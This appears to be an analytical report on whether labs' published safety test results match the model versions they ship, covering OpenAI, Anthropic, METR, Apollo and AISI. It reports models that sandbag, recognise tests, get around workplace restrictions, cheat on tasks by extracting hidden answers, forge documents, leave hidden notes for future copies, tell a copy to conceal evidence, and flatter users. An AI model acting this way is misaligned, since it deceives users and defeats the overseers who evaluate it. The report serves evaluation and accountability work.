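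Real attempts are not independent, and classifiers may block a harmful answer after the selector has chosen it, so the effect in either direction is probably smaller. But the selector is part of the configuration, so an argument that the underlying model is safe is not enough. OpenAI could measure the selector's effect by running the same harmful requests through both settings, which would take far less work than repeating every capability test.

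### GPT-6 Astra

The Next Web (2026) reported on 4 September that OpenAI would offer paying customers a Pro version of its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The alignment chapter of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives several results at "maximum reasoning effort". For one of these, OpenAI placed Astra in simulated workplaces where the model ran into a restriction, such as a message denying access. Astra tried to get around the restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

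Testing at maximum effort is clearly better than testing only at a default setting. But GPT-5.5 Pro also used parallel computing, which is different from higher reasoning effort. If Astra's Pro version works the same way, these results cover the model that makes the parallel attempts but not the step that turns them into one answer.

Astra's results also show that a model's behaviour in a test can change with the effort setting. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, counted how often a near-final version wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. OpenAI reports that this happened in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. A model may behave better if it suspects it is being tested, so a low rate of bad behaviour at the highest setting is harder to interpret.

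More computing can't raise Astra's cybersecurity rating, because OpenAI already places it at Critical, the top of its scale, so the important question is whether the safeguards work as well on Pro. OpenAI's jailbreak tests cover part of this, since they measure how often the model withstands every attack in a series, with one harmful answer counting as a failure. To find out what a Pro user would receive, OpenAI would have to run the attacks on the Pro setting, with its selector and production classifiers switched on.

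## Anthropic's Claude: results from several snapshots and from variants without safeguards

Anthropic tests many versions of each Claude model, so readers of its system cards have to work out which version produced a given score. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company tested snapshots from several points in training. Some had full safety training, and others were variants without safeguards, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only". Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4 that it generally repeated every test on every snapshot, including the final release candidates.

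Anthropic compiled all the scores from every snapshot into a report for its chief executive, board and others, to help decide how strictly to protect the model. The public card gives the deployed model's results "unless otherwise specified". The exceptions include Apollo Research's test of an early Opus 4 snapshot.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Readers can't conclude from a reassuringly low score in the system card that the company was overcautious, because another snapshot may have scored higher.

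In the Opus 4.7 card that Abraham and Bucknall describe, Anthropic published some of the highest scores across snapshots, so readers can see more of the evidence behind its risk judgment.

### Why a developer would report the highest score

Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4 did better on weapons tests, while others did better on hacking or autonomous work. A company that tested only one snapshot could miss an ability that more training or better prompting would bring out in the released model.

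Pooling also protects against a score that is too low by chance. Suppose a developer wants to catch any model that can solve more than 35% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the test has a standard error of 4 percentage points. A model with a true ability of 36% will score below 35% about 40% of the time. If the developer tests five snapshots with this same ability, and their errors are independent, all five will score below 35% only about 1% of the time.

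However, the highest score overstates ability. Suppose five snapshots can each solve exactly 30% of the tasks, and each measured score is 30% plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The largest of the five errors is on average 1.163 standard errors above zero, so the expected highest score is 30 + 1.163 × 4, or about 34.7%. The chance of a false alarm at the 35% line rises from about 11% with one snapshot to about 43% with five.

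A developer can reasonably accept more false alarms, which may lead to unnecessary safeguards, to avoid missing a danger that may lead to a catastrophe. The overstatement is probably smaller in practice than in this example, because snapshots of one model answer the same questions and share some errors.

Readers still need to know how many snapshots went into the maximum. With ten snapshots instead of five, the expected highest score in the example would be 36.2%, and a reader could mistake the increase for progress. The pooled results may also combine one snapshot's biology score with another's hacking score, describing a system that never existed. Combining scores this way is acceptable for planning against the worst case but misleading in a comparison with another company's single model.

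### Why pooling doesn't work for behaviour

The highest capability score is a cautious estimate because the released model shares most of its training with the other snapshots. But refusal rates can change from one snapshot to the next, because developers train the model between snapshots partly to change how it behaves. Anthropic says that early versions of Opus 4 occasionally agreed to harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks, when given certain instructions, and that further training largely resolved this.

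If Anthropic pooled the worst behaviour of all its snapshots, it would attribute to the released model a fault that the model may no longer have, while pooling the best behaviour could hide a fault that remained. Anthropic has to test the released model itself to find out how often it refuses.

Earlier snapshots can still provide evidence about behaviour. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic reported that none of the snapshots it tested showed significant signs of systematic deception (quoted in Gruber, 2025). A co-author of that assessment later argued that a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up during training. This makes negative results from several snapshots more convincing than one from the final snapshot alone, but they don't show how often the released model deceives.

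### Testing until a snapshot passes

One critic of the Opus 4 card argued that Anthropic's procedure weakens its evidence. If a company runs the same tests on many snapshots, uses the results to guide training and stops when the model passes, the released model is certain to pass. It may have learned to behave well only in cases like those in the tests, or it may recognize a test and behave well until release.

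The released model could also have passed by chance. Suppose a flawed snapshot has a 20% chance of passing. If a company tests five such snapshots with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The company could then release a snapshot that passed and truthfully report the result. The tested and released versions would match, but the result would be weak evidence of safety.

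Two people who co-wrote the alignment assessment replied. One said that Anthropic had not trained Opus 4 against a fixed set of deception tests and had not worked very hard to make it pass the assessment. He accepted that the critic's description fit more ordinary behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. He also said the assessment was never meant to prove that Opus 4 was safe to release. The judgment that it was safe depended on the model's limited ability to cause a catastrophe and on the new protections against misuse.

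The other co-author said that when Anthropic had used one test heavily in training, it gave more weight to other tests. The company had not kept any test aside until the end, but he did not think this had seriously distorted the results.

These replies largely answer the suggestion that Anthropic trained Opus 4 to pass its deception tests, though outsiders have to take the company's word for it. The criticism is stronger for refusals, because Anthropic says in the card that its experts promptly passed their findings to the training team, which improved later versions. That is a sensible way to build a safer product, but the final tests may show a higher refusal rate than the model would have on harmful requests that neither team had thought of.

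The criticism hardly applies to the dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic considers the highest score from any snapshot, so it gains nothing by releasing a snapshot that happened to score low.

Anthropic could disclose in a few sentences how many snapshots it tested and which tests guided training, but disclosure would not remove the selection effect. To remove it, the company would need to evaluate the final snapshot with tests that had played no part in training or choosing it. The critic suggested something similar, in which the training team would get feedback from some tests rarely, or only once.

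Even in new tests, a model might still recognize that it is being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

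### Publishing results with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test models both before and after adding safeguards and publish both sets of results. Neither set is enough by itself. A model that knows little about weapons may be safe to release even if it rarely refuses, but the developer would need better safeguards before releasing a more capable successor.

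The researchers tried this on four then-current models. They measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were innocuous enough that the models almost never refused them. To measure refusals, they had an AI model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
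|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

The knowledge test alone would not have distinguished GPT-4o from o1. The researchers set illustrative limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and only GPT-4o exceeded both. They called this a serious safety concern but said the limits were arbitrary. With a knowledge limit of 80%, none of the models would have counted as dangerous.

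With 39 requests, GPT-4o's rate has a standard error of about 8 points, so its true rate could easily have been 40% or 60%. But the gap between it and the other models is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. A bigger weakness is that the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards and had to estimate the models' knowledge from the released versions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is now mainly useful as an illustration.

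*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), the longer paper behind the post, considers the objection that one good argument for safety is enough, so there is no need to measure how often a model refuses if it can't help build a weapon. The paper answers that refusal rates show whether the safeguards will be good enough for later, more capable models. This is a good reason to publish both results, but a weaker reason to delay a release when one of them already shows that the model is safe.

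They also criticized Anthropic for testing "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term or publishing the matching results with safeguards. The Opus 4 card partly addresses this criticism. Opus 4 gave harmless answers to 98.43% of plainly harmful requests without its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards and 98.76% with them. The safeguards cut the share of harmful answers by about a fifth, from 1.57% to 1.24%, and blocked every harmful answer about biology. Because Anthropic released Opus 4 with these safeguards, 98.76% is the better estimate for its users.

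That comparison is easy to interpret because only the safeguards changed, whereas an early helpful-only snapshot also differs from the released product in its training.

### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, Anthropic began selling one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block many requests about biology and hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had looser safeguards and was for approved users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported a low level of misaligned behaviour for Mythos 5 and said Fable 5's would be similar because the underlying model was the same.

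This argument is more convincing than OpenAI's argument that o1's two checkpoints had the same base model, because Fable and Mythos have the same final weights. It applies to tendencies that come from the weights, such as a habit of deceiving users, but not to results that depend on the extra safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says that it used final snapshots unless otherwise specified and that each section names the product tested. The results also include some from a helpful-only variant, which is not the same as Mythos. Anthropic writes at one point that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards", but elsewhere describes its safeguards as more permissive than Fable's. Mythos 5.1 still refuses malicious requests because of its training.

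| Tests in the 5.1 card | Version tested | Relevance to Fable 5.1 users |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming on biology and chemistry | Mostly an earlier helpful-only snapshot | Ability behind the safeguards |
| Automated tests on known biological weapons | Earlier helpful-only snapshot for several scores | Ability behind the safeguards |
| Automated tests on novel biological weapons | Final Mythos 5.1 | Ability behind the safeguards |
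| Hacking ability | Mythos 5.1 | Ability behind the safeguards |
| Search for critical jailbreaks | Fable 5.1 | Applies directly |
| Influence campaigns | Helpful-only variant | Ability if the refusals fail |
| Harmful requests, user wellbeing and bias | Mythos 5.1 | Applies where Fable adds no safeguard |
| Audit for misaligned behaviour | Mythos 5.1 | Same weights, without Fable's extra safeguards |

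The refusal results need the most careful interpretation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Fable 5.1 users would probably receive fewer such answers about biology and hacking, because Fable blocks many of those requests. On self-harm or political bias, Fable users get the same model as Mythos users, without those blocks. The safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, also improved the results. In July, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 5 likewise did better with the claude.ai system prompt than through the programming interface without a system prompt. A company that builds its own product on the model can't assume that its users will see the claude.ai results.

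Anthropic also contradicts itself about the weapons tests. In its summary of the catastrophic-risk chapter, it says it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it says several scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because the final model's refusals would have lowered them. It doesn't identify those scores, so readers can't tell which version earned the 0.81 reported for Mythos 5.1 on one virology task, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable.

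This probably didn't affect the release decision, because Anthropic was already treating the model as able to help make known weapons. A label beside each score would fix it.

The choice of version matters more for novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold partly because it was poorly calibrated on technical matters and lacked original ideas. The expert testers, who mostly used the earlier helpful-only snapshot, had reported guessed figures, overoptimistic plans and designs that kept returning to the same solution. Anthropic concedes that such problems may be worse in the helpful-only variant, so removing the safeguards could have made the model look less dangerous than the released one. But Anthropic also saw some of these problems in Mythos 5.1 itself, and it ran the automated tests for novel weapons on the final version.

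Anthropic calls the earlier snapshot "representative" but gives no comparison alongside that claim. It also says the helpful-only variant still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, but gives no rate there. Bowen and colleagues made a similar complaint about "low-refusal" models the year before.

A yes-or-no entry about the tested version can't record these differences. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, notes in its index of AI companies' safety practices that Anthropic ran its final safety evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the released version, but the same entry lists helpful-only variants as part of the test setup. A separate audit scored Anthropic highest for naming the tested snapshot, but even Anthropic has mislabeled results. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures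 in three sections and recorded the correction in a dated changelog.

The newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes them as the same underlying model. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that the company ran extensive safety tests on that model before release.

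However, Fable 5.2 users receive some answers from other models. According to Help Net Security, when Fable blocks a request, Anthropic serves an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 if the request is about hacking and from Opus 5 if it is about biology. Tests of Mythos 5.2 don't measure how safe those answers are. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. To check that for the whole product, Anthropic would have to send the same harmful requests to both versions and judge the answer that reaches the user, whichever model wrote it.

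## Outside evaluators: what they are given to test and what they are told about the release

Developers also give unreleased models to outside organizations for testing. An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to want a good result, but it can test only the version it receives. It usually has to rely on the developer to explain how that version relates to the one to be released. METR, the nonprofit that tested an early checkpoint of o1, has since tested several other OpenAI models with increasing access.

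### GPT-4.5: an earlier checkpoint for seven days

In the GPT-4.5 system card of 27 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that METR had evaluated "an earlier checkpoint" and had access to it for seven days. METR ran quick experiments on autonomous work and AI research, using agent software tuned for o1. It estimated a *time horizon* of about 30 minutes, which means that the model could complete tasks of that length about half the time. (METR measures length by how long a task takes a person.)

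OpenAI also shared some internal results, which put GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1. METR's results agreed with these, so its findings were more reliable than if they had rested on a week of testing alone. But METR warned that testing a fully trained model gives only limited assurance, partly because the model might *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform.

OpenAI repeated its usual caveat that numbers for the production model "may vary slightly", but in its section on METR it did not say what it had changed after the checkpoint METR tested. OpenAI ran a final set of automated capability tests on the launched model, while METR's independent check covered an older version. Running the same tests on both versions would have helped to show whether METR's finding still applied.

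### GPT-5: test results plus a checklist

According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results three weeks later, on 1 August, six days before the release. METR could also read the model's private reasoning in some of the tests.

OpenAI summarized METR's findings in the GPT-5 system card. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. It tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to significantly mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or to be able to survive and spread outside human control.

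Test scores alone couldn't support all of this. METR used another AI model to search the reasoning from 789 runs for signs of sandbagging and found no clear evidence. But a model good enough at hiding its intentions would leave none, and METR also found that GPT-5 sometimes recognized it was being tested. METR therefore sent OpenAI an *assurance checklist*, a set of questions about facts only the developer could know.

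METR wrote down the assumptions its results depended on and asked OpenAI whether each was true. For example, the scores would be too low if OpenAI had trained the model to hide its abilities. OpenAI answered that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. The scores would also be too low if OpenAI had tools that made the model much more capable, and OpenAI answered that it knew of none that would drastically improve performance.

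METR's conclusion therefore depends on OpenAI's statements being true. Suppose METR is 95% confident in its conclusion if every statement is true, and 90% confident that every statement is true. Its overall confidence should then be about 86% (0.95 × 0.90), plus the chance that a statement is false but the conclusion is still right. More testing may raise the 95% figure but does little to raise the 90% figure.

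METR reports in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers increased its confidence in the results. That seems reasonable, because a specific written answer is better evidence than silence. But none of OpenAI's published answers addresses whether the checkpoint METR tested was the one OpenAI would release. OpenAI did say it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results. That would rule out a much higher score for the released version only if OpenAI had tested that version. OpenAI published only summarized examples, so its full answers may have been more specific.

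METR's report did not make clear which GPT-5 model METR had tested. Sato, who works at METR, confirmed in an online discussion that it was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that the report should have specified this.

OpenAI gave dates for the versions tested by another evaluator, SecureBio, which measures biological risk. SecureBio had an ordinary version from 13 July and a variant without safeguards from 26 July. The dates help to explain why the variant, oddly, scored lower than the ordinary version on a test of knowledge about human pathogens (42.9% against 53.7%). The two versions differed in date as well as training, so a reader can't attribute the gap to the safeguards alone. But anyone who had seen only the later version's result would have underestimated the model.

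### A safety margin can cover a small mismatch

In its fourth conclusion about GPT-5, METR said it expected the other three to remain true after some further development, as long as the next improvement was no larger than the one from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. The conclusions would therefore still apply without another test if the released GPT-5 was slightly more capable than the checkpoint METR had.

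METR developed this approach in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model. It estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes and projected how far OpenAI's models might improve over the next six months. It started the projection 60 days in the past because OpenAI might have had equally capable models internally before the release. The high-end projection was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which METR still considered too low for the catastrophes it was assessing.

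A margin like this protects against ordinary growth in ability, but METR assumed there would be no exceptional breakthroughs or unusually large increases in computing power. The margin also doesn't protect against changes in behaviour, because there is no trend from which to predict how often the next checkpoint will deceive its users.

### A dated record of changing checkpoints

METR also published a record of its access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which shows how unsettled a model can be shortly before its release:

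| November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR receives an early checkpoint |
| 5 | METR sends OpenAI the assurance checklist |
| 7 | METR receives a second checkpoint |
| 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 | METR learns that the second checkpoint is to count as final |
| 12 | METR learns that a bug may have affected that checkpoint, and that it should ideally repeat its tests |
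| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |

METR collected its main results after the warning about the bug. Some of the supporting evidence came from the early checkpoint, including 11 of the 31 AI research task transcripts that METR searched for signs of sandbagging, and three of the five attempts at each of two long programming projects. METR labeled this evidence, so readers can see how much depends on the early checkpoint. Both checkpoints failed every attempt at the programming projects.

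This record contains most of the details missing from OpenAI's short description of the GPT-4.5 test. Outsiders still have to take OpenAI's word that the checkpoint was final. METR says it did not verify OpenAI's answers to the checklist and assumed they were true.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version

For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safeguards. It also provided updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR therefore had the released weights from the start, but it could not produce a reliable time horizon because the model cheated so often. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

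| How METR counted runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR said none of these was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Although METR had the right version, it based this conclusion largely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

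METR thinks the model's rate of cheating can depend on the prompts in METR's agent software and the exact wording of the tasks. The model might therefore cheat more or less in a customer's product, even if its weights are the same as those METR tested.

METR also saw overt misbehaviour, and OpenAI told it about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected the incidents, but if a later model misbehaved less, it would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR said an ordinary pre-release test couldn't rule this out, and that doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

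### Who approves the report

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public reports. METR says it was informally understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and that their review did not change its conclusions or tone. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and it warns readers not to treat the reports as robust formal oversight.

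Sato said METR's public GPT-5 report left out details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report METR gave OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of this affected the conclusions. The missing wording still matters to outsiders, because "no known technique drastically improves performance" could mean very different things depending on how OpenAI defined "drastically".

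The same arrangement could keep a mismatch from the public, because an evaluator who learned in confidence that the developer had trained the model further after the test might need the developer's permission to say so. Nothing suggests that this happened with METR, which published the warning about the bug. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

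### Apollo Research and the early Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo gave the model a goal and put it in situations where deceiving people would help achieve it. The snapshot deceived more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought its schemes would probably not have worked in practice. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally".

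Anthropic published this advice in the system card and said that it concerned an early snapshot. It said the findings largely matched its own, and attributed them mostly to the snapshot's willingness to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt. Anthropic had accidentally left the only dataset of harmful system prompts out of the later stages of training. It restored the data and made several other changes. In a separate test, early snapshots had almost always agreed to act as deceptive products, such as a medical app that sold sham treatments, while the final model was about as cautious as earlier Claude models.

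However, Anthropic had not repeated Apollo's tests on the final model. It disclosed this and wrote that, based on similar scenarios, it believed the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models. In *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter found it strange that Anthropic had received such advice and not hired Apollo again for the final tests. The commenter praised the card overall and judged companies that didn't admit such risks much more harshly.

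Apollo Research later ran its tests on the released model and published the comparison in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. When Apollo gave both versions a goal without stressing its importance, or in one task gave them no goal, the released version schemed about half as often as the early snapshot. When Apollo told them that nothing mattered except their goal, the rates did not differ significantly. The released version schemed less on four of the seven tasks and more on the other three.

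Apollo found no improvement under the most forceful system prompt, where Anthropic's explanation implies the improvement should have been largest. This may be because Anthropic had trained the model to resist openly harmful instructions, whereas the goals Apollo gave it were often harmless in themselves, such as expanding renewable energy. Anthropic's belief about the final model was also only partly right, since even the halved rate was higher than that of any Claude Sonnet model Apollo tested. Anthropic may have been right in comparison with other companies' models, because Apollo found that more capable models generally schemed more.

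Apollo became less sure of its advice. It hadn't known how Anthropic trained the snapshot or what protections Anthropic planned to add, and it found it hard to predict real-world behaviour from artificial scenarios. It said it should have recommended investigating the cause and doing more safety training before deployment. It also said people had sometimes misunderstood the original advice, although Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) correctly reported that the advice applied to an early version.

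Anthropic disclosed almost everything a reader needed, including that the tests had not been repeated. The case for repeating them was still unusually strong, because an outside expert had advised against deployment and Anthropic had since changed the behaviour in question.

### Testing GPT-6 Astra without its classifiers

On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with software they rely on. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off.

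The result is evidence of what the model tends to do when those classifiers don't block it, but it doesn't measure how often the public product would complete an attack. OpenAI could also have changed the model before release. AISI had made a similar point in August about tests in which it switched off other models' classifiers and gave the models access to the open internet. It wrote that this combination did not reflect how the public receives such models.

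### When to give evaluators access

Early access gives a developer time to act on an evaluator's findings, but it also leaves more time for the model to change. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, as miclchen notes, and OpenAI released the model two weeks later. The UK institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch in September 2025. A model tested that close to launch is more likely to match the released one, but the developer has little time to retrain it if the testers find something serious.

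Evaluators can almost eliminate the mismatch between the tested and released versions by testing after release. METR tested several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without the company's involvement, and could use the same published weights as everyone else. But after release the public already has the model, and the evaluator can't get private answers from the developer about how it was trained.

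METR pointed out that a company can use a model internally, or thieves can steal it, long before customers see it. If METR had found GPT-5 capable of serious harm, it said, the best time to add protections would already have passed when it received access. For risks that arise before release, an early snapshot that staff already use may be the right one to test.

A developer can give evaluators an early snapshot for slow work, such as expert red teaming, and then have them repeat the quick automated tests on the final version. This provides most of the benefit of both testing early and testing the final version. METR had a preliminary report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two days after it learned of the bug, so repeating such tests need not take long. The developer has to settle on a final checkpoint several days before release and not change it after that.

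## Updates after release, and whether outsiders can trace them

Settling on a final checkpoint ensures the tests match the product on release day, but the developer can replace the model a week later without changing its name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT. In April 2025, one update went so badly that OpenAI withdrew it and explained publicly how it tests and announces such changes.

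### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out the new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* quotes the release note, which lists better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the company had improved the model's intelligence and personality. According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), OpenAI shared no new benchmarks because the improvements were hard to quantify.

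The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about users' mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

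On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Between Thursday and Tuesday, people using "GPT-4o" could have received the old model, the new model, or the new model with different instructions. Because OpenAI moved users over gradually, someone who knew the exact time of a conversation still could not always tell which one had been used.

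OpenAI had tested the version it released. It ran its usual tests of maths, coding and chat, along with safety tests that mostly covered malicious users. Staff tried the model by hand, and OpenAI gave it to a small group of users to compare their reactions with those of people on the old version. The scores were good and the users liked the model. Some staff testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the scores and the users' reactions. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so repeating them would not have revealed the problem.

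OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. A combination like this could easily escape retesting under a rule that exempts small changes.

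OpenAI also admitted that it had communicated badly. It had not announced the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle, and its release notes contained too little information. Digital Trends' *OpenAI dropped new GPT-4o, won't say what changed* (2024) quotes a different explanation for an earlier GPT-4o update. OpenAI wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how the answers differed but was still researching how to measure and communicate this. That is a fair excuse for not describing every change in tone, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left out the new training signal in April 2025, which it knew about without measuring anything.

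After the rollback, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely.

A month later, on 6 June, OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier to adjust the length of answers, and its monitoring tools had then detected more content flags. The page has no separate entry for that deployment. OpenAI did not tell users how many more flags there were or what kind of content caused them.

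### The GPT-5 update of October 2025

OpenAI disclosed much more about its 3 October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. That day, it told users that it had trained the model to recognize distress and respond better to it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a comparison run of the new version and the 15 August version on the same tests. The addendum came out on 27 October, 24 days after the update.

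| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new test) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Attack planning, with images | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Hallucination rate on those questions (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.52 |

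The first five rows give the share of answers that OpenAI's policies allow. In OpenAI's main set of harmful requests, 12 of 13 categories improved. The exception was extremism, where the change was small.

The two new tests did not exist when OpenAI launched the August version, so it ran them on that version later. OpenAI judged that 73% of the August version's answers in the mental-health test broke its rules. It had built the test from cases that its models handled badly, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations was presumably far lower. The tests OpenAI had in August could not have revealed this weakness, but it could measure the weakness later because it had kept the old version available.

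OpenAI also published the scores that got worse. The factual test has about 4,000 questions. Assuming the two runs are independent, a rise of 3 percentage points in the hallucination rate is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably real. A customer who used the model to look up facts would have wanted to know this on 3 October.

The comparison probably overstates the improvement for ChatGPT's users. Before the update, OpenAI's router sent some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model instead of GPT-5 Instant. From 3 October, OpenAI sent these conversations to the new GPT-5 Instant, which it said handled them just as well as GPT-5 Thinking. For people whose messages had gone to the reasoning model, the relevant comparison is GPT-5 Thinking against the new GPT-5 Instant, but the addendum has no scores for GPT-5 Thinking.

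### How OpenAI documented updates in 2026

OpenAI continued to announce many updates in short notes. On 4 February 2026, it disclosed that a change on 10 January had accidentally reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2's Extended setting, and said it had restored the setting. A capability test run on Extended during those 25 days could have underestimated what the model could do at the restored setting.

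Some notes also left out changes in safety behaviour. OpenAI's release note for the 28 May update to GPT-5.5 Instant described answers that were easier to read, with fewer bullet points. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from 6 August, includes safety scores for GPT-5.5 Instant before and after that update. The share of acceptable answers rose from 0.836 to 0.989 on difficult requests for sexual content, and from 0.604 to 0.797 on requests for gore. Users benefited from these changes, but a researcher who had tested the model in early May could not have learned from the note that those results were out of date.

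The August card covers new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in ChatGPT. OpenAI kept the July versions in Codex, its programming product, and in ChatGPT Work. Each model name therefore referred to two versions at once, and OpenAI distinguished them by month in the card. It said it ran the behaviour tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most people use, and the capability tests at the highest.

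In the same card, OpenAI disclosed that the new Sol did worse on self-harm in long simulated conversations than the model it replaced. The share of acceptable messages fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a decline OpenAI called statistically significant. It released Sol anyway because experiments with real users had shown no increase in bad answers about self-harm. In April 2025, OpenAI had also trusted user data over a warning from its own testers. With Sol, however, it had looked for the specific harm among users, and it published the warning on release day, so outsiders could judge the decision.

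OpenAI has continued to publish separate documents for some updates. Its *Deployment safety* page lists one for the October 2026 update of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another for an update of Luna on 29 October, five weeks after Luna's release.

Corrections have become easier to find too. OpenAI explained o1's checkpoints in a section whose date appeared only in a footnote, but it keeps a dated change log in the GPT-6 Astra system card. In an entry from 22 September, OpenAI says it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly.

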